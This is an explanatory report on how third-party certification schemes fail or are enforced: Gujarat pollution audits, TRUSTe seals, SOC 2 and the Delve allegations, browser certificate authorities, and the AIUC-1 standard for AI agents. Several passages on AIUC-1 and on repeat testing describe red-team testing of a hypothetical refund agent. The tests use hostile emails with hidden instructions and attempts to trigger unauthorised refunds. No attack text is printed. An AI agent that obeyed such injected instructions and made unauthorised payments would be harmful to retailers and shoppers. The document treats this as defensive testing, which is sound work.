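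Regulators have since adopted some parts more readily than others. Gujarat required random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The state's regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay a predetermined fee, 3ie (2019) reports. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment but leave audit fees to government guidelines. The rules also let firms commission audits themselves. Experts told Mongabay India that the scheme's integrity would depend on auditors' independence (*External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). If a firm can commission an audit and negotiate the fee, random assignment may not protect the auditor from pressure.

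### What a private scheme owner could copy

A scheme owner can decide who may audit under its standard and write conditions into its contracts with auditors and vendors. These powers are enough to copy all four parts of the Gujarat package, even though a scheme owner cannot close a factory or cut off its electricity.

| Part | What the scheme owner would do | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
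| Random assignment | Pick from approved auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest | Vendors, through a small administrative charge |
| Central payment | Collect a set fee from each vendor and pay the auditor whatever the result | Vendors, but not directly to the auditor |
| Repeat checks | Hire a separate laboratory to rerun a random sample of tests | All certified vendors, through a levy; perhaps large buyers or insurers |
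| Accuracy bonus | Pay more to auditors whose results match the repeat checks | The same pool, with lower pay for inaccurate auditors |

Repeat checks may be easier for AI agents than for factories. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a vendor can preserve the exact version of an agent that the auditor tested. A second laboratory can then send it the same hostile emails, along with new ones that neither the vendor nor the first auditor has seen. Agents do not always respond the same way, so small differences in the results would mean little. But if the first auditor reported 2 wrong payments in 1,000 attempts and the laboratory found 30 in 1,000 with the same emails, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

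Random assignment of auditors may be harder with AI agents, because an auditor needs time to learn how a complicated product works and a young scheme may have only two or three qualified auditors. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

In Gujarat, research funds paid for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept the cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the total cost at $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and the benefits at $7,300. Most of those benefits went to people who would otherwise have breathed or drunk the pollution. A private scheme would have to recover its costs from vendors or buyers. Buyers could pay for audits directly, but one retailer could rely on a certificate that another had paid for, much as investors once photocopied ratings instead of buying them. So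 vendors would probably still pay, but they could not reward a particular auditor for a good result.

This would make a strict certificate somewhat more expensive. In the earlier example, the strict certificate cost Tallis 10. If testing made up half of that, repeating a fifth of the tests would add 1. Without a gatekeeper, Tallis would then choose the strict certificate only if about 89% of buyers could tell it from the lax one, up from 78%.

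A scheme owner that earns a fee from every certificate may also prefer not to find out that its auditors are lenient. Central payment would then move the conflict of interest from the auditor to the owner. The owner could reduce this risk by having the laboratory report to a committee that includes buyers and by publishing how often each auditor's results differ from the repeat checks.

Vendors' freedom to leave is a bigger obstacle. The law required the Gujarat plants to submit audits, yet about 30% of those in the study did not submit one in a given year. Tallis can move to a scheme that lets it choose its own auditor. A scheme owner that adopts the whole package alone may have honest auditors but few clients, unless large buyers or marketplaces refuse certificates from schemes without similar checks.

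## Privacy seals and SOC 2 reports for software companies

Websites have been able to choose their own certifier since the late 1990s, when many began to display privacy seals. A seal was a small logo, often on a registration or checkout page, meant to reassure visitors about how the site handled their personal data. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal. Its founders included companies that hoped private certification would prevent regulation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year.

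### Why untrustworthy sites wanted a seal

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

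The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited sites.

| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor's tests marked as untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and domain type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail such tests in more ways. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), the journal version, reported the same result.

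Economists call this pattern adverse selection. It arises when applicants know more about themselves than the certifier does, and the worst ones have the most to gain. Shoppers already trust a famous retailer, so a seal adds little to its sales, but it can make an unknown site full of spyware look respectable. A strict certifier would make that site remove its spyware first. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. In Edelman's data, about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, against 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's trust in a site.

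In the forum-shopping model, weak products need strict certifiers because users know how lenient each certifier is, but many web users evidently did not know this. Edelman suggests that they learned slowly and still judged the seal by its early members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. (The 2006 list includes members outside the main comparison, which is one reason the percentages differ.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that good ones had stayed good, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

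TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool and not an authority on privacy. The objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. A site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how lax the seal's rules were than of poor enforcement. But enforcement also looked weak. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a member to make a change.

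The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, BBBOnLine, cost about as much, but the Bureau examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites failed. At the rate among other sites, about seven would have, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. The closer examination also created a backlog. The seal's website reported only 631 certificates ever issued, and the Bureau eventually closed the scheme to new applicants. Edelman's data do not show whether applicants left it for TRUSTe or did without a seal.

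The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit after becoming a business. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) then approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. Advocacy groups called the sum far too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews, as MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported. A penalty of that size mostly takes back the gain from skipping reviews, so a certifier that expects to escape detection some of the time could still profit from skipping them.

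### What a SOC 2 report covers

Large US companies commonly ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which is longer and more detailed than any seal. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria and rules for the examination. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may issue the report (Journal of Accountancy, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, 2026).

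For a SOC 2 report, the supplier writes a description of its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. It also lists its controls, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. The auditor designs tests of those controls, records the results and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

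Suppliers choose which system the auditor examines and which of five subjects to include: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, but a supplier doesn't need a control for every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The supplier and auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. Tallis could therefore get a clean report that covers its servers but not its agent's behaviour.

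The AICPA stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report describes what the auditor tested and any problems found, so a buyer who reads it can judge whether the work was relevant and thorough. But the AICPA restricts it to parties who know enough about the supplier's system and services to understand it. Researchers could use a public list to check TRUSTe's members, but they have no comparable way to study SOC 2 reports.

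### Compliance software and cheaper audits

Suppliers used to collect evidence for the auditor by hand, in dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software now connects to their systems and gathers much of it automatically. This can make an audit cheaper without making it less strict, and the software's vendors argue that it has allowed more companies to get SOC 2 reports.

The vendors also changed how auditors find clients. Dozens of vendors now compete, some promising a result in weeks or even hours. Most are not CPA firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send clients to them. An auditor who is strict with Tallis risks losing one client, but if a vendor sends that auditor two hundred clients a year, one strict audit may put all of them at risk. In the earlier example, a clean report brought the auditor repeat business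 worth 2, and referrals on this scale could make that figure many times larger.

Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some high-volume providers are identical apart from the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said mid-sized audit firms face "intense fee pressures". Both work for firms that compete with the cheaper providers, so they have an interest in the complaint. The warning about cheap "audit mills" in Kelly (2026), a *Boardroom* article for internal auditors, comes from a writer on compliance.

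SOC 2 resembles a market that has tipped to one standard but where auditors still compete. The AICPA published its criteria in 2017 and revised the points of focus in 2022. The pressure that Linton and O'Brien describe grew while the text hardly changed, so someone comparing rulebooks would have missed it.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance-software company founded in 2023, raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of its clients, saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public and alleging that Delve was writing the reports itself. In March 2026, Deepdelver (2026), an anonymous author who worked for one of those clients, published an analysis of the files in *Delve*.

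Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because companies often start from a template when they describe their systems. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. One of the four concerned deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves, so if the reports were accurate, none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the audit period. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million. Deepdelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in its own description.

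The post also said that over the previous six months more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms, which Delve presented as American. Deepdelver alleged that both operated from India behind US mailbox addresses and signed whatever Delve prepared. The evidence on addresses is relevant to Delve's marketing, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested the controls, because a firm in India can carry out a proper audit. Deepdelver also accused Delve of supplying clients with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

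Delve's chief executive had already denied the December claims. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that the chief executive confirmed the leak but assured clients that their audit reports were valid. In the full email, which Deepdelver reproduced, the chief executive blamed human error for the leak and called the documents drafts. A draft might contain placeholder results that an auditor replaces after testing. Deepdelver replied that final reports matched their drafts apart from a digital signature, but showed this for only a few companies. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence of whether they did the tests.

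LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes software for connecting to AI models, has since publicly dropped Delve after a malware incident and the growing allegations, according to a news item on Simplify's *Delve Technologies* page. It planned to redo its certifications with another software vendor and an independent auditor. The decision shows a loss of confidence but does not establish that LiteLLM's old reports were false. The AICPA's guidance describes the same warning signs without naming Delve or ruling on its auditors. The central claim, that auditors signed reports without testing anything, remains an allegation.

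Deepdelver's account of being a client is also useful evidence, though it comes from one unnamed company with a grievance. The company negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $13,000, and Delve cut it to $6,000 once the company made clear that it was considering a competitor. The company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Many of its large buyers never opened the resulting report. Others asked for supporting documents, such as the results of a penetration test that had not taken place, and the company lost several deals. By this account, the client went along with a weak audit until some of its buyers began to check.

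### What the AICPA has changed

The AICPA's quickest measures concern auditors' conduct. In April 2026 it published ethics guidance on contracts with software vendors (Journal of Accountancy, *SOC engagements*, 2026). The guidance warns against bundles in which the vendor sets the audit fee, deadlines that ignore the auditor's judgment, and heavy dependence on one vendor for referrals. Under the guidance, an auditor who cannot reduce a serious threat to independence should turn down the work. The guidance binds accountants but not the software vendors, most of which are outside the profession.

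The AICPA also changed its instructions for peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. SOC2Auditors' *AICPA peer review SOC 2 auditor quality* says that firms with SOC 2 clients are reviewed every three years. A reviewer who looked at a single SOC 2 file could easily miss a template that the firm had used for every client, and in May the AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five audits led by different partners, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If the firm used identical risk assessments, samples and tests without regard to each client's risks, the reviewer should class the audits as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to fix its quality system or submit to outside reviews. From June, AICPA staff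 planned to contact the leaders of these peer reviews in advance.

This directly addresses the copying that O'Brien described and Deepdelver alleged. It is weaker than the checks in Gujarat, where a second team measured the pollution again. Peer reviewers mostly examine the auditor's files, so they may not notice invented records that differ between clients. A dishonest firm could use a language model to reword hundreds of reports in an afternoon.

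Proposed changes to the attestation standards, which govern how accountants conduct these examinations, could help auditors detect invented records. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), the changes would require auditors to consider whether evidence is relevant and reliable, and whether there are signs of fraud. The AICPA (2026) announced the proposals on 5 February, partly to deal with sustainability reporting and not in response to Deepdelver's post. It received 23 responses and was still discussing them in August. If it adopts the changes on the proposed timetable, they will apply to audits that begin on or after 15 June 2029, more than three years after the Delve allegations.

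In October the AICPA proposed new criteria for judging controls, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the update to streamline the criteria and cover technologies such as AI (*SOC reporting AI risks Trust Services Criteria*). A November proposal concerns how suppliers describe their systems, and clearer descriptions could make it harder for Tallis to leave its agent out of scope unnoticed. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA is piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with AIUC. But new criteria will make little difference if an auditor doesn't test against them.

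### Buyers who file the report unread

None of these measures changes who chooses and pays the auditor, a change that was central to the Gujarat experiment. Under SOC 2, the supplier still does both. If its customers only want to see that a report exists, the supplier has little reason to pay for a careful one.

Buyers can already use an AICPA database to check an audit firm's peer-review status and the date of its latest review. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes, however, that readers of SOC reports easily overlook peer review. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating audit firms a badge. A badge would save buyers time, but the AICPA would have to refuse it to some firms in its own profession. If it gave the badge to nearly every firm, the badge could attract weak auditors for the same reason TRUSTe's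 seal attracted weak websites.

A large buyer, such as a retailer with two hundred software suppliers, could search the SOC 2 reports it already holds for identical test results, much as Deepdelver did with the leaked files, and ask for a new audit wherever the results look copied. The search would take little effort, and it would give suppliers a reason to care which auditor they hire.

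## Web browsers as enforcers of certificate standards

A web browser checks a website's certificate on every visit and can block the page, whereas buyers can file a SOC 2 report without reading it. The certificate is a file that links a web address to a cryptographic key. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. Without the certificate, an attacker on a café's wireless network could offer a different key, pose as the bank and collect the customer's password. Fraudulent shops can get certificates too, so a certificate is not evidence that a site is honest.

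Organisations called certificate authorities issue website certificates. Some charge a fee, while others, such as the non-profit Let's Encrypt, do not. Before signing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the web address and, for more expensive certificates, confirms which organisation is behind it. The browser accepts the certificate only if it can trace the signature to an authority in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system.

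An authority that checks less saves money and issues certificates sooner. Most of the risk falls on other people because, as *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains, any authority on the list can vouch for any website, including one that never hired it. A bank that pays for the most careful authority is no safer if an attacker can fool the most careless one. Even a fully informed bank therefore gains little from a strict authority, unlike the informed buyers in the earlier example, who would pay more for a strict certificate.

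However, prices did not collapse. In the early 2010s the market leader charged about $1,000 for a type of certificate that a rival sold for $100. Large customers probably paid for support and a familiar name, neither of which is evidence of careful checking.

### How root stores became a gate

*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all the software it examined took its list of trusted certificate authorities from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google has since given its Chrome browser its own list. A certificate from an authority that isn't on these lists is worth almost nothing, so access (*g* in the earlier example) makes up nearly all of a certificate's value. A website cannot choose its visitors' browsers, whereas builders who disliked LEED's rules on wood could use another rating system.

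In 2011 an attack on DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority that had passed its regular audits, showed how much damage one weak member of the list could do. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the attack for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and thought it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for Google's websites, which attackers used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs.

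DigiNotar had also kept quiet about the false certificates for six weeks, although some were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives this silence as one reason for removing the company permanently. The removals in effect ended DigiNotar's certificate business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Dutch public services also relied on DigiNotar, and the Dutch authorities persuaded Microsoft to delay its update, according to the programme of the hacker conference 29C3.

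Browser makers raised minimum certificate standards partly through a shared set of rules, the Baseline Requirements. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes these rules, and browser makers require authorities to follow them to stay on their lists of trusted authorities. When the security company Symantec decided in 2015 that one of its root certificates would no longer comply, Google announced in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (Sleevi, 2015) that it would drop that root.

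Public logs of certificates made violations easier to find. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, describes how authorities submit each new certificate and get back a signed timestamp. Browsers require timestamps from several logs before they accept a certificate, so an authority cannot hide a certificate and still have it work. Site owners and researchers can spot false certificates in the logs, though the logs don't prevent authorities from issuing them. Only the browser makers can then punish an authority, by removing it from their lists of trusted authorities.

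Symantec was a harder case than DigiNotar because it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015. In March 2017 Google said that an inquiry into 127 faulty Symantec certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out when, it said, every major authority had made such errors (The Hacker News, 2017).

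Symantec was so large that removing it overnight would have broken a large part of the web. The final plan, set out in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), therefore gave customers time to move to new systems run by an independent operator. Chrome then withdrew trust in Symantec in stages over several releases, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records.

### The removal of Entrust, step by step

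The evidence against Entrust, a large American certificate authority, began with a small omission that it reported in March 2024. Thousands of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust at first argued that revoking them would disrupt customers for no benefit, and it kept issuing certificates without the link. It also noted that anyone could find the affected certificates in the public logs.

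The problem affected 26,668 certificates and 944 customer accounts, and the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Banks, airlines and government agencies objected, and Entrust gave them more time. Paul van Brouwershaven (2024), who filed Entrust's incident report on the delay, blamed it on confusion about the rules and on customers who could not replace certificates quickly by hand. By 1 May, Entrust had dealt with only 55% of the certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). When 8,580 remained, an outside commenter calculated from Entrust's data that JPMorgan Chase had 2,798 of them and Delta Air Lines 1,684.

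Mozilla initially said it was not considering removing Entrust, then issued a public warning. It described the original errors as relatively minor but said Entrust's response had made them much worse, and that Entrust had made similar promises after incidents in 2020. Mozilla asked for a report by 7 June with root causes, a timetable and measurable goals, and Entrust met the deadline. Members of the public compared the new commitments with the old ones and found several that were nearly identical. Some also objected that Entrust charged extra for automatic renewal, which would have made replacing certificates faster.

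On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments by Entrust. Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explained that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had broken. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, admitted that the company had given customers extensions that the rules did not allow.

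Customers could keep using certificates issued before the cut-off until they expired, but then needed a new supplier. Entrust arranged to vet applicants for SSL.com, another authority, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any failures. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo, in January 2025 (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo (2025) said in September that it had finished moving more than half a million certificates. SSLMate argued that browsers should have limited the expiry dates of Entrust's certificates instead of their issue dates. Some software that copies the browsers' lists cannot apply partial removals, according to *No Root Store Left Behind*.

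Neither browser maker alleged that an attacker had exploited the faulty certificates. The removal was still arguably justified, because an authority that takes months to replace harmless certificates might be just as slow with dangerous ones. The case is good evidence that browser makers enforce their rules even against a large company with powerful customers, but it is unknown how much safer the removal made users.

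### Three votes on certificate lifetimes

A certificate is accurate on the day an authority issues it, but the web address may later change hands or someone may steal the key. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't always receive the revocation notice. A shorter lifetime limits how long the certificate can be misused, even if revocation fails. It also requires more frequent renewals, which customers disliked.

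| Forum vote | Certificate authorities (yes–no–abstain) | Browser makers and other software companies (yes–no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1–24–3 | 2–2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 11–20–2 | 7–0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 25–0–5 | 4–0 | Passed |

The 2019 proposal would have cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about a year. Under the existing rules, an authority could check a site's details, reuse them 825 days later and issue a certificate for another 825 days, so an error could last four and a half years. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records unanimous support from the software companies, but the proposal also needed support from two-thirds of the authorities and got 35%.

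Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, wrote that Entrust voted no because it thought the proposal addressed "hypothetical security issues" without a full analysis of the benefits, and because customers opposed it. In a survey by DigiCert, another certificate authority, 81% of respondents opposed the change and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates. The survey had 545 responses, according to a message quoted by Sleevi (2019) in *Ballot SC22*. The burden on customers was real, but those who renewed by hand had little reason to consider the risk to other sites' visitors.

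Apple then imposed a similar limit without a vote. In February 2020 it told a Forum meeting that its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, starting in September. Entrust (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root certificate of an authority that issued longer ones. Few websites could risk turning away everyone with an iPhone, so the whole market adopted Apple's limit. The authorities could vote down a change to the shared text, but they could not stop a browser maker from rejecting certificates.

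In 2025 Apple proposed a schedule for reducing the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in March 2029, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records no votes against it. At least six certificate authorities that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025. SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027, according to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

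Some authorities may have changed their minds as automation spread. Several also sell software that manages renewals, so shorter lifetimes could bring them business. But they had also seen what happened the last time they voted no, so their vote is weak evidence that they agreed.

### Costs and accountability

A site that renewed its certificate by hand about once a year under the 398-day limit must now renew about twice a year, and will have to renew about eight times a year under the 47-day limit. Automation removes most of the work, but a small organisation with old equipment may have nobody to set it up. The Taiwanese certificate authority TWCA abstained in the 2025 vote partly for this reason. In a statement reproduced by Helme, it warned that some sites might give up encrypted connections. It also said there was no way to show users how much risk the step from 100 days to 47 would remove.

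When browsers stop trusting a certificate authority, customers can be left with fewer and more expensive choices. After Google stopped trusting StartCom, a cheap authority, one site owner complained in Google's public forum that American rivals charged more than ten times as much. Entrust's business went to a competitor after its removal, and each removal may leave the remaining authorities larger and harder to replace.

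The public has no vote on browser makers' decisions about certificates. In 2017 Google noted that Mozilla discussed its decisions about trust in public before making them, while Microsoft and Apple did not. The email thread *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020) shows that certificate authorities were still asking Apple to put the details of its 398-day limit in its published policy three months after it announced the limit. Google also issues certificates, so it can remove competitors from its browser's list of trusted authorities. The old voting rules were hardly more democratic, because they let companies that sold certificates block protections for the public. Browser makers would be more accountable if they published their evidence, let authorities reply and allowed outside appeals, and none of this would give sellers a veto.

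### Whether the same conditions hold for AI agents

A few companies control how people reach websites, and a site needs to work in all the main browsers. Tallis, by contrast, can sell its refund agent directly to a retailer, or leave a strict marketplace for another one. Gatekeepers are therefore likely to have less power over agents in general, though a few card networks may have power comparable to that of browser makers over agents that make payments.

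Outsiders can inspect a certificate, and a browser can check its expiry date instantly, but a wrong refund by an AI agent appears only in the retailer's private records. TRACE's records of what an agent ran could help, but they may contain customers' data, so companies are unlikely to publish them in full. A scheme owner could still publish which version of an agent each auditor tested and how.

Suppliers are also harder to replace than on the web, where one authority's certificate works much like another's. If a marketplace stopped accepting an auditor's certificates, Tallis would need a new audit, and few other firms might be qualified to do it. The marketplace could do as browsers did with Entrust, accepting existing certificates until they expire but refusing new ones. Removing the agent itself would be more disruptive, since retailers may have connected it to their orders, payments and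 customer records.

Browser makers share the blame when certificates fail, because one careless authority endangers all their users. Google observed that people also often blame the browser when it is the only one to reject an authority. By contrast, a bad refund agent mainly harms one retailer and its shoppers, and a marketplace that hasn't vouched for the agent or agreed to cover losses can blame the vendor.

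Browser makers don't depend on fees from the certificate authorities they police, so removing Entrust cost them little revenue. An AI agent marketplace that takes a commission loses money when it removes a popular agent, and it would lose the most by removing the agents with the most users.

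## AIUC-1, an agent standard tied to insurance

TRUSTe collected its fee whether or not a website with its seal later proved untrustworthy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, says it has more to lose, because it arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and had raised $40 million by September 2026. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

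### What the July 2026 text requires

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulators), reproduces the 15 July release. That release has 51 requirements in force across six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | What one of them would mean for Tallis |
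|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one shop's customer data from reaching another shop |
| Security | 10 | Detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful answers every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from making refunds it has no authority to make |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve a change of model |
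| Society | 2 | Set up or document safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks |

The requirements depend on the agent's capabilities, design and setting, and some are optional. The optional ones include flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across all its risk categories, giving users a way to pause or redirect it, and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. Tallis could therefore get a certificate for an agent that sends refunds without human approval, if it restricts the agent's tools, limits its transactions and logs what it does. The standard does not set the transaction limit, so Tallis could propose $50 or $5,000.

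AIUC recommended more than this to the Financial Stability Board. It wanted bank staff to be able to pause an agent, and banks to test whether pausing works. A bank's agent can do more damage than a refund agent, which may justify the difference. AIUC-1 also calls for vendors to have a plan for failures, and lists the ability to freeze the system as an example of what to include.

Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its purpose, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. Vendors also need quarterly tests against deliberate attacks. Mindgard, which sells such testing, puts the number of attack scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained*. It adds that many use variations of the same technique, and that the number matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent's tools and permissions. For example, a retailer would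 learn little about Tallis's product from a thousand attacks on a voice agent.

The published requirements for these tests set no maximum failure rate, so it is hard to tell what makes an agent fail. In AIUC's example, an assessor tries to get an agent to make an unauthorised refund, and the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings and any retest. An agent that made two wrong payments in 1,000 attempts might therefore pass or fail, depending on criteria that a buyer would find only in the report. In the terms that Judge-Lord and colleagues used for forestry, AIUC-1 has a broad scope, but little can be learned about its performance level from its text.

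AIUC-1 has grown. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, counted 49 requirements in an earlier version, including seven on data and nine on security. Data and security have since gained one requirement each, apparently those on leaked passwords and on insecure code that agents write. A revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents. AIUC also merged a requirement to share transparency reports into a broader, optional requirement on transparency. That may have loosened the standard on one point, but the text as a whole shows no sign of a race to the bottom.

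If Tallis replaces the model behind its agent, AIUC-1 requires it to run its own tests and get approval from the person responsible. The listed requirements don't include an outside test then, so a change made just after one quarterly test could go almost three months before outsiders examine it. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess the affected controls after a change to a new model.

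### How an agent gets its certificate

Certification begins with choosing which agents to cover. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says a company with several agents typically starts with those that make the most decisions on their own, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. AIUC's staff then compare Tallis's policies, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard to identify gaps, and help close them. Most companies complete the process in four to eight weeks.

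AIUC tests the agent itself, and the auditor checks the rest. Auditors review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, which lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

This division of work limits the damage a lenient auditor can do. An auditor who wants to keep Tallis as a client might accept a doubtful document, but cannot skip the simulated attacks, because AIUC runs them. But AIUC tests an agent that its own staff helped to prepare, so a bad result may reflect on their advice. In its account of the process, AIUC doesn't mention a second laboratory that repeats its tests, the way engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

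A failed quarterly test puts the certificate at risk, but AIUC has not published a grace period or a procedure for fixing the problem, according to Mindgard. A retailer that relies on the certificate would want to know how long Tallis has to repair its agent, and whether anyone will tell customers in the meantime.

### Auditors and certified vendors

At least four firms offer AIUC-1 audits: Schellman, Sensiba, the British standards body BSI, and the security company Coalfire. Sensiba describes its accreditation as provisional in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, and Coalfire (2026) announced its provisional accreditation on 13 May.

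The number of certified agents is less clear, and AIUC's filing doesn't give a total. ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI, was the first company to get a certificate, and the sales-coaching company Alpharun also has one. Mindgard lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies "signing up early", but elsewhere it says they helped develop the standard, which they could do without certifying an agent.

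Support from potential buyers has grown faster, or at least more visibly. Schellman reported a consortium of more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies, and Sensiba later gave a figure of more than 250. These leaders could create a large market for the certificate by requiring it from their suppliers, but they can advise on the standard without doing so.

### The insurance and who pays claims

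Liability insurance could make Tallis less careful, since the insurer would pay for its agent's mistakes. To counter this, AIUC makes both the price and the availability of insurance depend on audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The insurance covers vendors and their customers.

A lower premium could also help a strict certificate compete. In the earlier example without a gatekeeper, Tallis chose the strict certificate only if at least 78% of buyers could tell it from the lax one. If an insurer charged Tallis 3 less for holding the strict one, the required share would fall to 44%. The discount works only if Tallis wants insurance anyway and the insurer can tell the two certificates apart, though an insurer has more reason than most buyers to learn how.

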